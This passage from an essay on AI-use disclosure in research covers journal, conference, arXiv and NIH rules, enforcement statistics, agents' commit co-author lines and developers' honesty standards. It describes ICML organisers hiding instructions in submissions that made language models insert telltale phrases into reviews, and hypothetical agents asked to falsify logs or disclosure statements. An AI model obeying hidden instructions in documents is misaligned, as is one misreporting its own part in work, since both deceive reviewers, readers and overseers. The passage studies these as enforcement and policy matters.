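Such records take up storage, are far too long for most readers, and may contain private data, which for this paper would include hospital records. The table belongs in the paper and the record in a repository for anyone with a reason to look, with restricted access where necessary.

### Kretschmer's case for mandatory disclosure

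William Kretschmer, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, became convinced that disclosure was urgent while reviewing for SODA 2027, a leading algorithms conference. The conference received about 50% more submissions than expected. At least 12 of the 42 papers assigned to him were poor and relied heavily on AI. Half of these were obviously bad, but the others were harder to spot. One got good scores from experts who had read its polished opening pages and hadn't noticed that the later proofs were empty. The people who submitted another paper admitted that they had never read it. They were testing whether referees would notice, and planned to train their paper generator on the reviews.

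SODA already required authors to disclose AI use, but Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, says the policy was so vague that it was effectively useless. He reports that authors who broke it were rarely disciplined, and that only a few of those who followed it gave enough detail to help reviewers. He wants journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences to require detailed statements, and researchers to treat them as part of the research. He argues that authors who are in doubt should give more detail than necessary. His essay begins with such a statement, which lists the facts he asked GPT-5.6 Sol to find or check and mentions that he used it to find words he could define but not recall.

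SODA had a mandate, so his experience supports the demand for detail more than the demand for a mandate. A longer form won't deter people who submit papers they haven't read. But if they have to state who checked each proof, they must either admit that nobody did or tell a specific lie, which a conference can punish much more easily than a vague statement.

According to Weaver and colleagues, some researchers would find it excessive to document how they verified an AI system's output. Software can reduce this work. For example, CTAN's *mathAIdisclose*, a package released in 2026 for the typesetting system LaTeX, links disclosures to particular lemmas and theorems. The work also seems small compared with the time an agent saves.

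It is also hard to say which uses of AI need disclosing. Turner (2026), in *I'm Skeptical of AI Disclosures*, lists uses in increasing order of involvement: correcting a typo, fixing grammar, shortening a sentence, tightening an argument, suggesting the argument and writing the whole discussion. Nobody would declare the first, and most people would object to the last, but they disagree about where to draw the line. Conversations with an AI are just as hard to classify. *The Disclosure Tax* (2026), an essay on mathematicians' reluctance to mention AI, points out that mathematicians don't footnote a colleague who heard an idea over coffee.

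The boundary is blurred in these examples, but many uses fall clearly on one side. Even Turner agrees that AI used to conduct research belongs in the methods section. Conversations with a model can follow the custom for colleagues, so that researchers mention a model that supplied the strategy of a proof but not one that only served as a sounding board. For other tasks, a venue could ask its own researchers what should be disclosed. In *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026) asked 109 computer scientists to rate how necessary disclosure is for 21 tasks, from 1 (never) to 5 (always). Generating synthetic data averaged 4.02, proposing hypotheses 3.54 and writing or editing code 2.96. Ratings rose by about half a point when the AI did most of the work with loose supervision. They suggest making disclosure mandatory for tasks that score at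 least 3.5, recommended for those between 2.5 and 3.5, and optional for the rest.

Finding relevant literature scored only 2.46, which would make disclosing it optional. That seems a mistake for any paper that claims to be first, because readers need to know who searched the literature and how, as the dispute over OpenAI's sphere-packing paper showed.

The most serious objection to requiring disclosure is that nobody can enforce it. Turner argues that a detector can't reconstruct how somebody wrote a paper, so dishonest authors can leave the disclosure box empty and only honest ones have to explain themselves. *AI-generated conference submissions*, a message on a computer science mailing list, reports that the publications board of the ACM, a large computing society, has debated whether requiring disclosure still has any point when most use goes undisclosed. Hosseini and colleagues once favoured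 mandatory disclosure of AI writing help but changed their minds in *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary* (2025), partly because authors can't accurately say which words came from the AI.

But journals rarely investigate conflict-of-interest statements either, and those statements are still useful because they make concealment a clear breach if anyone discovers it. The case for requiring disclosure is strong when the agent's task affects the result, as in all of Kretschmer's worst examples. It is weak for help with wording, which is hard to separate out and matters less to readers.

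### Whether honesty lowers trust

Authors have reason to fear that readers will think less of them for disclosing AI use. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises 13 preregistered experiments by Schilke and Reimann, with more than 3,000 participants, in which disclosure reduced trust. Participants saw the work as less legitimate, even if they had already suspected AI was involved. The experiments measured trust in people and organisations, so they don't show how disclosure affects a paper under review.

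Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, showed abstracts of machine learning papers to 69 readers who knew the field. Each paper had a human-written abstract, a version edited by a language model and a version written entirely by the model. Some readers knew which version they were reading, while the others had to guess and did so badly. According to Leysen and colleagues' summary, the informed readers rated all three kinds higher than the guessers did, and most often preferred the edited version. This suggests that readers judge abstracts more favourably when they are told how the text was written than when they are left to suspect AI use. The study doesn't show that disclosure is better than not mentioning AI at all, because asking the other readers to guess made them think about AI too.

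Leysen and colleagues tested disclosure statements directly, but on AI reviewers. They replaced only the section on AI use in 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027, with up to nine versions for each paper. Six AI reviewers then produced 23,652 reviews. The table shows how the average rating changed compared with a statement that the authors had used no AI.

| Statement | Change on a 0–10 scale | Statistically significant for |
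|---|---|---|
| AI helped with writing, code or research | −0.07 to +0.13 | No reviewer |
| An AI agent planned and ran the experiments, analysed the results and drafted the paper, and the authors reviewed each step | −0.48 to +0.03 | Three of six |
| AI did everything | −4.12 to −0.22 | All six |

Small changes in rating can alter decisions. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference that accepts the 27.4% of papers rated highest by a single AI reviewer. They then replaced the statement in one accepted paper at a time with the statement about an agent. Reviewers with a significant penalty rejected 8 to 18 percentage points more of the accepted papers than they would have from a second review alone. Real conferences use several reviewers and a human chair, so the effect may be smaller. The study also used only one wording for each level. Among the statements about AI use, only the one saying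 that AI did everything didn't say the authors took responsibility, which may explain part of its penalty.

The penalty is only partly a bias, though Leysen and colleagues call it one because the papers were otherwise identical. If disclosure is meant to help readers judge reliability, it has to be able to affect their judgment. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found unsupported results in agents' papers, which is a good reason to look harder at an agent's numbers. But the reviewers who imposed the penalty didn't check the code or data, so honest authors got lower scores and any errors stayed in the paper. Leysen and colleagues suggest that conferences could require the disclosure statement but hide it from an AI system that rates papers.

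No study appears to have tested whether a statement disclosing AI use is enough on its own to change a human reviewer's rating. Authors expect it to be. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Why Authors Aren't Disclosing AI Use* (2026) says they stay silent mainly because they fear repercussions, since a single hostile editor or reviewer can get a paper rejected. It adds that many researchers trust their own use of AI but not other people's.

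A rough calculation shows why hiding an agent's work is tempting. Suppose that disclosing it raises a good paper's chance of rejection by 10 percentage points, and that journals catch one concealment in a hundred. Authors then do better by hiding it unless getting caught is more than ten times as bad for them as a rejection.

*The Disclosure Tax* describes this as a coordination problem. If everybody disclosed, a statement about AI would be as unremarkable as a software citation, but the first authors to disclose are penalized in a way that later ones won't be. Leysen and colleagues make a similar point about conferences that accept a fixed share of papers. If every paper disclosed and lost the same number of points, the ranking wouldn't change. Removing the disadvantage of disclosing is a better reason for a mandate than the information disclosure would produce, but a mandate does this only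 if most authors comply.

### How much use goes undisclosed

Most papers written with AI help don't disclose it. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76 that disclosed using AI for writing, about 0.1%. The rate had risen to 0.43% by early 2025, but signs of AI in the wording suggested about 40 times as much use. That ratio is rough because the method can't distinguish a sentence polished by AI from one generated by it, and some authors may have thought that polishing didn't need a statement. About 70% of the journals in the study had a policy on AI, and two-thirds of the disclosing papers came from those journals, so having a policy seems to have made little difference.

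Authors also admit to not disclosing their use of AI. In a 2025 Springer Nature survey, summarised in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025), about half of all use was undisclosed. Among doctoral students and other early-career researchers, the share was more than three-quarters.

Disclosure is much more common when publishers or conferences ask authors for it directly. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) found disclosure statements in 1.1% of engineering articles from 2024 and 3.7% from 2025, concentrated at Elsevier, which asks for a separate declaration. Mohapatra and Pruthi found them in 64% of the papers submitted to ICLR 2026, which encouraged authors to include a section on AI use. Computer scientists may also be more open about AI than other researchers, so the request probably doesn't explain the whole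 difference.

For *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) read all 152 preprints posted in two fields of mathematics during one week in September. Fifty-three reported using AI for the mathematics itself, eight reported other uses, six reported using none, and 85 had no statement about AI. He wrote to all the authors, and several promised to add a statement. The 85 papers without one are hard to interpret because their authors may have used no AI, thought their use too minor to mention, hidden it, or never considered the question. Weaver and colleagues are therefore consulting on whether to require a statement even from authors with nothing to disclose.

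Existing disclosure statements often leave out what readers want. In Mohapatra and Pruthi's survey, 71% of researchers expected authors to take responsibility for AI-assisted work, but authors did so in only 23% of the ICLR statements. Nearly all the statements (96.5%) mentioned editing text, which respondents thought hardly needed disclosure. Only 2.1% mentioned synthetic data, though authors probably use AI for that much less often. Ninety-five submissions contained the same three-paragraph statement word for word. It included everything the respondents wanted, but it can't have accurately described what 95 unrelated teams did.

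Agents are starting to appear in these statements. Leysen and colleagues read 160 statements from ICLR 2027, which requires them, and found 24 that described an AI system doing research largely on its own. None of the 160 said that the authors had used no AI.

### Naming an AI system in a code record

Programmers can record who did what more precisely. Most use Git, a program that stores every change to a project as a "commit" with an author, a date and a message. Lines at the end of the message can name other contributors. The "Co-authored-by" line was designed for people who wrote a change together, and the hosting site GitHub displays everyone named on that line as an author. The newer "Assisted-by" line names a tool without calling it an author.

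Some coding agents credit themselves in commits by default. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ends its commit messages with a "Co-Authored-By" line naming Claude, which the user can turn off. GitHub's coding agent lists itself as the author and the person who assigned the task as co-author. These defaults give software the authorship that ICMJE denies it in papers. They do less harm in code, where the line is mainly a record for maintainers of how a change was made, and hardly anybody reads it as a claim to academic credit.

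Large open-source projects have chosen different rules. Under the Linux kernel's guidance on coding assistants, contributors should add an "Assisted-by" line with the agent's name and the model's version. Agents may not add "Signed-off-by", the line in which a contributor certifies the right to submit the code under the project's licence. A person has to review the code, sign it and take full responsibility. This is very close to Mo's principle, since one line records the agent's contribution and another names the accountable human. Fedora, a Linux distribution, requires disclosure when a significant part of a contribution comes unchanged from an AI tool, and LLVM, a compiler project, asks contributors to label substantial amounts of generated material. Gentoo, another Linux distribution, banned AI-generated contributions in 2024.

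A commit record shows which lines an agent changed and when, which is more than almost any paper does, but it doesn't show where the agent got them. Huiberts describes popso, a solver for optimisation problems, which its creator built with AI and advertised as "written from scratch". A developer of a rival program found that parts of it came from two existing solvers, HiGHS and SCIP. Claude's comments in the code showed that it had used those solvers as direct references. A "Co-authored-by" line would have accurately disclosed Claude's part but given no credit to the people who wrote HiGHS and SCIP.

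Researchers who publish code need both kinds of information, and readers of the paper may never open the repository. The standard Weaver and colleagues are drafting covers only articles for now. Until a standard for code exists, a paper can state that an agent wrote the analysis code and link to the commits.

### When the user would rather not disclose

Suppose the student with the cycle-lane paper asks her agent to add the sentence "No generative AI tools were used in this work." The agent should refuse, because it knows from its own session that the sentence is false, and readers would rely on it. It can explain why and offer an accurate statement instead.

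It is harder to say what the agent should do if the researcher only asks it to leave out the disclosure statement or turn off the co-author line. Removing the line from a private repository misleads nobody. If she is submitting to a journal that requires a statement, the agent should tell her about the rule and offer a draft. The decision is then hers, because she has to answer for the paper.

One argument for the agent disclosing its part without the student's consent is that its silence may help her deceive the journal. A human assistant who had done most of a study could complain to the university if the student hid his work. But the assistant would be defending his own claim to credit, and the agent has no career to protect. The agent may not know whether the student disclosed its work on the submission form or the journal gave her an exemption. Disclosure can also expose private facts.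 Mohapatra and Pruthi warn that a statement about translation may reveal to reviewers that the author isn't a native English speaker. Researchers who feared their agent might report them would also keep information from it, which would make its work worse and its records less complete.

An agent should be open with its user about its part in the work, and should not contact a journal without the user's knowledge. It should also refuse to falsify a record. If a student asks it to put her name on an analysis that it ran, or to change the logs so that 30 variants become one, complying would mean fabricating evidence that other people may need. If a reviewer asks who ran the analysis and the student has the agent draft the reply, the draft shouldn't say that she ran it.

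## The rules of journals, conferences, preprint servers and funders

An agent that reminds its user about disclosure rules has to know which ones apply. Several may apply to one piece of research, because the user might win a grant for it, post it as a preprint, present it at a conference and publish it in a journal. Funders, preprint servers, conferences and journals all hold people responsible for what their AI tools produce, but they differ on what authors must disclose, whether reviewers may use AI and how to punish violations.

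Most of the current rules are less than a year old. ICMJE (2026) announced a new section on AI in January, and the text is in ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*. The preprint server arXiv has a standing policy on generative AI and clarified its penalties in May 2026. Machine learning conferences revise their rules every year. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* covers the 2027 meeting, and the NeurIPS main-track handbook covers 2026. NeurIPS (2026) set a stricter rule for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting results. The US National Institutes of Health, the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, issued a rule for grant applications on 30 July 2025 (NIH, 2025).

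In the table, desk rejection means that the organisers reject a paper without completing peer review.

| Body | May an AI be an author? | What must authors disclose? | What is exempt? | May reviewers use AI? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICMJE | No | Which tool, and for what purpose | Nothing listed | Only if confidentiality is assured or the authors agree | None named in the AI section |
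| arXiv | No | Significant use, by the field's standards for describing methods | Minor use | No peer review | One-year suspension for unchecked output |
| ICLR 2027 | AI policy doesn't address it | 12 kinds of task, including hypotheses and proofs | Disclosure of 16 other kinds is only recommended | Yes, within limits | Possible desk rejection |
| NeurIPS 2026, main track | In effect no, since every author needs a profile with a career history | AI that is an important, original or non-standard part of the method | Spelling, grammar, editing, basic coding help | Not "unsanctioned" models | Rejection or sanctions for ethics violations |
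| NeurIPS 2026, position papers | As above | Any use in preparing the paper | Nothing, though copy-editing is allowed | Not to write reviews | Desk rejection |
| NIH | Leaves this to journals and institutions | How AI was used (advice) | Limited help with applications is allowed | Not for critiques | No consideration, or loss of the grant |

### What authors have to disclose

ICMJE's rule has the widest scope but requires the least detail. Authors must name a chatbot even if they used it only to fix a comma, yet one sentence could be enough to disclose that an agent did the whole study. ICLR had a similarly broad rule for its 2026 meeting, which required authors to disclose any use of a language model, but its 2027 rule depends on the task.

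The new list is more useful, but some of its boundaries are hard to apply. Authors must disclose AI that helped to "implement methods", while disclosing AI that helped to "create or edit software code" is only recommended. In most machine learning papers these are the same work. Authors must also disclose AI that proposed a hypothesis, but not AI that found the research topic or searched the literature. Authors could therefore comply without revealing that an agent chose the subject and was the only one to check whether the result was new.

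Venues also disagree about translation. ICLR requires authors to disclose it, whereas Programming Journal's *Use of Artificial Intelligence* groups it with spelling and grammar correction, as a limited tool that works on text somebody has already written. Programming Journal's approach seems closer to the purpose of disclosure, because a translated argument is still its author's.

The rules also conflict on whether intent matters. Under ICLR's policy, authors violate the code of ethics if their paper contains plagiarism produced by a language model, with no exception for authors who didn't know about it. In reminders written with the federal Office of Research Integrity and published in May, NIH (2026) said that misuse of AI tools may become research misconduct if it is intentional, knowing or reckless. Suppose an agent reproduces Byeongjun Park's method and the agent's user, after a proper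 search, honestly believes the method is new. She has broken ICLR's rule but probably hasn't committed misconduct under NIH's.

This difference is reasonable, since a conference is deciding about a paper, while a misconduct finding can end a career. Both approaches stop a user from blaming the software. The US National Science Foundation's misconduct policy, which NIH quotes, does the same by covering plagiarism that a person commits "through the use or assistance of other persons, entities, or tools", including AI. Hosseini and Resnik asked for this kind of wording.

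ICMJE tells authors not to list an AI as an author, for the accountability reasons that Resnik and colleagues set out. It also tells them not to cite one as an author, which makes it harder to credit an agent's work. *Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the policy of the Philippine head and neck surgery journal PJOHNS, extends this to any reference that lists an AI as an author. All 48 papers accepted at Agents4Science have an AI as first author. A surgeon writing for PJOHNS who built on one of them would have to credit it as prior work, but the policy tells her not to cite it. She could leave the AI out of the reference, but that would give the human co-authors more credit than the paper's byline does.

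The editors were probably trying to stop authors from citing a chatbot's answer as evidence. A better rule would require authors to cite a published work under the names listed on it, and prohibit using a model's unpublished output as a source.

### Reviewers and confidential manuscripts

A reviewer receives an unpublished idea in confidence. If she puts the manuscript into a chatbot, the chatbot's operator may keep the text or train on it, as Buckmaster feared had happened to his drafts. She may also let the model make the judgment that the editor asked her to make. A secure model addresses only the first problem.

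ICMJE's rule on AI in peer review deals mainly with confidentiality. Reviewers, editors and publishers shouldn't upload a manuscript to an AI system that can't assure confidentiality unless the authors explicitly permit it. NIH prohibits reviewers from using generative AI for their critiques. NeurIPS tells reviewers not to share submissions with "unsanctioned LLMs", and bars them from using a submission's ideas in their own work until those ideas are public and the author has given the appropriate permission.

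In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) let authors and reviewers choose between two policies on the use of language models in reviewing. Policy A banned them. Policy B let reviewers use them to understand a paper and related work and to polish a review. According to ICML's *Intro LLM Policy*, authors could insist on Policy A for their paper, but any of them who also reviewed had to be willing to follow Policy A as reviewers.

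Policy B required a "privacy-compliant" model, which included institutional subscriptions, models that reviewers ran themselves, and ordinary consumer accounts whose owners had opted out of training. ICML acknowledged that this was an oversimplification. The rule works reasonably well for a chatbot that only reads the file, but an agent can leak a manuscript in other ways. If a reviewer asks an agent whether the main idea is new, the agent will search the web, and its queries may reveal the idea to a search company even if the model runs on the reviewer's own computer. An agent that keeps notes between sessions could also suggest the idea months later, when the reviewer is working on something else and has forgotten the manuscript.

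None of the rules compared here mentions search queries or an agent's memory. A reviewer who is allowed to use AI could avoid both problems by turning off web access and memory, but the agent would then be much less useful for checking novelty. She could search for well-known parts of the method herself and leave the authors' additions out of her queries.

ICLR's 2027 *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* addresses the second problem, delegated judgment. It permits limited use of AI, but a reviewer who uses it to write or edit any part of a review must also submit her original, self-written assessment and her exchanges with the model. Using AI to write that first assessment counts as misrepresentation, and so does submitting a final review that differs substantially from it. The policy also notes that a reviewer could just submit her original assessment as the review.

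### Penalties so far

Conferences have published the clearest figures on enforcement.

| Conference | Breach | Papers desk-rejected |
|---|---|---|
| ICML 2026 | A reviewer used a language model after agreeing not to | 497 (about 2% of submissions) |
| NeurIPS 2026, position papers | AI wrote too much of the text | 178 (18.4%) |
| ICLR 2026 | Invented references | Some of the 779 rejected for all procedural and content violations |

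The ICML figure concerns reviewers' use of AI, not authors'. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers hid instructions in each submission that told a language model to include two unusual phrases in its review. They found 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed to Policy A. Of these reviewers, 398 were reviewing as a condition of submitting a paper, and the conference rejected their papers, even if their co-authors had done nothing wrong. The chairs penalised reviewers for breaking their agreement, which is much easier to establish than poor judgment, and did not assess the quality of the reviews.

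For position papers, NeurIPS required authors to write the text themselves and to use AI only for copy-editing or similar changes. The chairs used Pangram's commercial AI-detection software to classify passages of about 100 words, and scored each paper by the share of passages flagged as AI-generated. They rejected 77 papers with scores of at least 90%, and another 79 with scores of at least 80% because an author had other suspicious submissions. Another 123 papers, with scores between 80% and 90%, faced rejection unless their authors supplied evidence that they had followed the rule.

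The other 22 rejected papers scored at least 50%, and their authors had denied using AI or hadn't declared it. About 62% of all submissions (some 600 papers) scored that high, so roughly 300 of them faced neither rejection nor a demand for evidence. Under the chairs' thresholds, their authors must have declared that they used AI. Disclosure therefore protected authors here, though elsewhere they have reason to fear it. Still, the only evidence against any one paper was a detector's score. The software flagged none of 159 papers from 2022, before ChatGPT existed, but that sample is too small to rule out an error rate of up to about 2%. Audits of the software put the rate below 0.1%.

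Before its 2026 meeting, ICLR announced that it would desk-reject papers with extensive undisclosed AI use. In their retrospective, ICLR (2026), the chairs report that they enforced their AI policies largely by flagging AI-written reviews and looking for references to works that don't exist. Software checked the references against databases and the web, and at least three people then examined each paper with flagged references. The chairs don't say how many papers they rejected for undisclosed use, although about a third of submissions had no statement on AI. The 22 papers at NeurIPS are the closest thing to a count of penalties for non-disclosure, but those penalties also depended on how much of the text seemed to come from AI.

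arXiv announced its penalty in May. FlowingData (2026) reproduces the wording by Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section. If a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors didn't check a model's output, arXiv bans them for a year, on the grounds that nothing in the paper can be trusted. Invented references count as evidence, as do comments that a model left in the text, such as a reminder to fill in the real numbers.

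In CERN Courier (2026), arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, says that all co-authors who consented to a paper are normally responsible for it. With a collaboration of thousands, he says, arXiv would leave it to the collaboration to find and discipline the member who posted the paper, though it might suspend that person too. Suspended authors can ask for reinstatement, but some first have to submit work that has passed peer review, and the restriction typically ends after three such papers. He doesn't say how many suspensions there have been. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that anyone could enforce it at scale.

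The consequences of an invented reference depend on who finds it. arXiv may suspend the authors for a year, and ICLR rejects the paper. NIH warns that knowingly presenting such a reference as real could count as fabricating data. NeurIPS has been more lenient about papers it had already accepted. After an outside analysis found faulty references in some of them, it said that even if 1.1% of papers were affected, their content was "not necessarily invalidated" (quoted in *machine learning research is not serious research*, a 2026 post on a statistics blog).

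NeurIPS is right that an invented reference does not prove the experiments are unsound. It does show that nobody checked the final list. Maxim Topaz had checked every citation in his commentary before an editing tool added a fake one, and the fake citation did not weaken his argument. Rejection with a chance to resubmit seems proportionate for one fake reference, and a ban for several or for leftover instructions from a model. Journals have been far too lenient by comparison, as their response to the Lancet audit showed.

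### Why funders have a different rule

A theorem is true no matter who found it, so a journal can publish an agent's proof as long as readers know where it came from. But a grant application describes work that nobody has done yet, so the funder is partly judging whether the applicants have good ideas and will make good decisions when the plan goes wrong. A proposal written by an agent is poor evidence of either.

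NIH's rule on AI use took effect with the application deadline of 25 September 2025. NIH doesn't treat an application as the applicants' original ideas if AI "substantially developed" it or any section of it, and won't consider such an application. If NIH detects this only after awarding the grant, it can refer the case to the Office of Research Integrity, disallow costs, withhold future awards, and suspend or terminate the grant. Applicants may still use AI for limited tasks that reduce their administrative burden.

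The second part limits each principal investigator, the researcher who leads a project, to six applications a year. The limit covers renewals, resubmissions and applications led jointly with other researchers, but not training or conference grants. NIH had found that AI tools enabled investigators to submit more than 40 distinct applications in a single round.

The cap is easy to enforce because NIH only has to count applications. The originality rule is much harder to enforce because the notice doesn't define "substantially developed" and NIH relies on software that detects AI-generated content. The rule is about ideas, but the software examines wording. An applicant who writes up an agent's idea herself will therefore pass the check, while one who has her own idea but lets a model draft the methods section may fail it, even though her application is more original.

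Universities have to turn funders' rules on AI into statements that researchers can sign. Investigators at the University of California, San Francisco must certify that the final application contains their own original ideas and that AI did not substantially develop any section, according to the university's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*. The certification makes a false statement easier to punish, but each investigator still has to decide what "substantially" means.

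AI-assisted grant proposals may be less original. *The AI Grant Writing Paradox* (Griffin, 2026), a blog post by a company that sells grant-writing software, summarises a finding reported in Nature that AI-assisted proposals won NIH funding more often but scored lower on novelty and resembled earlier funded projects. Tang and Yang likewise found that agents' ideas stay close to the papers they start from. If reviewers already prefer such proposals, a rule about who wrote them only partly addresses the problem. NIH would also have to give novelty more weight in funding decisions.

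NIH has kept both the rule on AI use and the limit on applications. Its Grants Policy Statement, the standard terms for its awards, has covered both since a revision in March 2026, according to Northeastern University's *NIH Releases March 2026 NIHGPS Revision* (2026). The reminders in May listed applications and papers generated completely by AI tools, "including agents", among the cases NIH may investigate if the content could be incorrect, misleading or copied.

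They also advised applicants to describe clearly how they used AI. By describing this fully, an honest applicant whose agent did a lot of the drafting could provide the evidence that disqualifies her application. NIH could help by stating which uses are safe to report.

The cap has not stopped the growth in applications. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (September 2026) reported more than 35,000 applications under review for its January 2027 round, with the deadlines for small business grants still to come. The previous record was 33,640. To cope, most review panels will discuss only 30–35% of applications instead of about half.

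The cap could never have done much to limit the total number of applications. NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025) reported that only 1.3% of applicants had submitted more than six applications in 2024. Everybody else can use AI to write a second or third application and stay within the limit. NIH didn't attribute the increase to AI in its notice, so other causes may matter more. In August 2026 NIH was also considering a separate cap on how many research project grants a person can hold at once, as the title of its *What We Heard From You Regarding the Proposed Cap* (2026) indicates.

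Under an executive order, federal agencies now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to NIH's *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026), issued in October. A search for "AI" may therefore miss newer notices.

### The Leiden Declaration

Mathematicians have tried to agree on norms for the whole discipline. About 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists met at the Lorentz Center in Leiden in September 2025. Over the next eight months, a working group of 16 researchers from 15 universities wrote a declaration (Leiden University, 2026). The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) appeared on 2 June with the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. It has no penalties, so it depends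 on journals, societies and funders to adopt its recommendations.

Several of its provisions for individual mathematicians go beyond the rules of journals and conferences. Authors should include a section on the tools and computing resources they used. They are responsible for complete and accurate citations to prior work as well as for correct proofs. Because AI tools are known to attribute ideas badly, authors who use them have to make an active effort to find the sources that made the result possible. If they can't attribute it satisfactorily, they should say so in the paper. This provision is especially useful for agents' work, because it gives an honest author something to write when she doesn't know where a step came from and the model can't supply the source.

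Alper and colleagues ask collaborations between mathematicians and companies to meet, at a minimum, the same standards as anyone else. They say employees and contributors should be free to speak openly about a company's policies and priorities. In the same declaration, they call on mathematical societies to insist that results appear in peer-reviewed venues, with press releases and blog posts only in a supporting role, and to oppose the use of authors' work as training data without their consent.

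When OpenAI released its ten results in August, it referred to the declaration and argued that listing people as authors on a proof that came wholly from a model would mislead readers about what the model had done and what human intellectual work is. The declaration's signers had taken nearly the opposite position, that credit and responsibility belong to people and "should not be given to automated systems", because AI may obscure the human labour behind a result but doesn't replace it.

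OpenAI followed the declaration in some respects. It disclosed that its model had found the arguments, said that finding them cost roughly 2,000 dollars, and published computer-checked proofs. But the declaration also requires taking responsibility for the citations, which OpenAI did not do. It also announced the results on its own website before any journal had reviewed them.

OpenAI is right that a mathematician who put her name on a proof she had no part in finding would be misleading her readers. The signers are also right that naming only the model hides the people whose ideas it used, such as Cohn and Miller. But a byline has no place for people whose earlier work a paper uses, so their credit has to come from the references. OpenAI could have given that credit without changing its position on authorship.

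### An agent's paper under these rules

Suppose a researcher takes one of the 22 complete drafts from the Purdue experiment. The agents chose the problem, did the work and wrote the text. She spends two weeks checking the results and references, finds no errors and wants to publish the draft with a full account of how it was produced.

She can post it on arXiv, provided that she reports the agents' part and takes responsibility for the contents. arXiv's limit of two new submissions per author per month is a bigger obstacle. At that rate, one person would need 11 months to post all 22 drafts, and 30 years to post the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October. The limit constrains agents more than any disclosure rule does, although, like NIH's cap, it was not written specifically for them.

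Her paper would have no acceptable byline at a journal that follows ICMJE, because nobody clearly meets all four authorship criteria. The August paper on the Riemann zeta function has the same problem. Under the ICMJE section on AI, she should disclose the tool and what she used it for, but that section is written for papers where some person did enough of the work to be the author.

ICLR would consider the paper because it sets no upper limit on what AI may do, though she would have to disclose nearly every task on its required list. Its sample statement ends with the authors taking responsibility for the final content, which she can honestly do. Unlike ICMJE, ICLR requires disclosure of who did the work but does not make publication depend on the answer.

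The rule for the NeurIPS main track is less definite. Authors must describe agents that are "an important, original, or non-standard component of the approach". The handbook's example is a paper about using a language model to guide a search. If her paper compares two ordinary training methods, she could argue that the agents ran the study but were not part of the approach, and so disclose nothing. She could also argue that agents that did everything were obviously important. The second reading is better for readers, but the wording allows both. "Non-standard" will also cover fewer cases as more researchers use agents.

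If the draft were a position paper, the NeurIPS rules would conflict. Authors may use AI in the research behind a paper as long as people write the text, so she could comply by rewriting the agents' argument in her own words. But if the chairs doubted her, she would have to produce a version of the paper from before she used AI, to show that she had developed its substance independently. She would have no such version because the argument came from the agents, so she could not prove her compliance in the form the chairs ask for, though they may consider an equivalent.

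Her next grant application raises the same problem. Agents often suggest a follow-up when they finish a study, and she may prefer it to anything she had planned. NIH's rule allows her to describe the agents' results as preliminary evidence. If she also proposes their follow-up study, she has to decide whether AI "substantially developed" her application. She might have chosen the study from twenty suggestions, redesigned it and written every word of the application herself. The notice has no guidance on whether choosing and improving an idea makes it hers.

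## Training agents to give credit and report their own part

Journals and funders write rules for people, but an agent's habits come mostly from its training. A model that has learned to look for the source of a step and to report skipped checks gives its user a better draft and a more accurate account of how the agent produced it. Developers publish general standards for honesty, and researchers have begun to reward models directly for citing well. These rewards do much more to improve the references already in a draft than to fill in missing ones.

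### What developers ask for

OpenAI's standard is the Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. The current version dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganised it around five values, two of which matter most for research. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency require the model to tell the truth about its knowledge, actions and doubts. Care includes following relevant professional norms and doing work people can rely on. Citing earlier work is a professional norm of research, so a model that follows the Spec should do it. But following relevant social norms is a default, and the Spec's hierarchy lets developers or users override most defaults.

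The version from a year earlier (OpenAI, 2025) required models to respect creators and their intellectual property, and no user or developer could override that rule. Its two examples, a request for song lyrics and a request to get around a newspaper's paywall, both concern protected text. They would give little guidance to an agent describing Byeongjun Park's method in new words, because the agent would copy no text.

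The 2025 version is more useful on uncertainty because it ranks answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, and confident and wrong. The ranking also applies to the claim that a theorem is new, and an agent that has searched for two minutes has no grounds for making that claim confidently. In August 2026 OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). A user's statement that a problem is open can be such a premise, as it was for Erdős Problem 333.

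In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the October version of the spec similar to its predecessor in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so a model doesn't learn from them what to do in difficult cases. Research credit raises many difficult cases. For example, general values don't settle what an agent should do when a user asks it to shorten the reference list to fit a page limit and the cut would remove the closest earlier paper. They also don't settle whether an agent's method resembles an older one with a different name closely enough that the agent should mention it.

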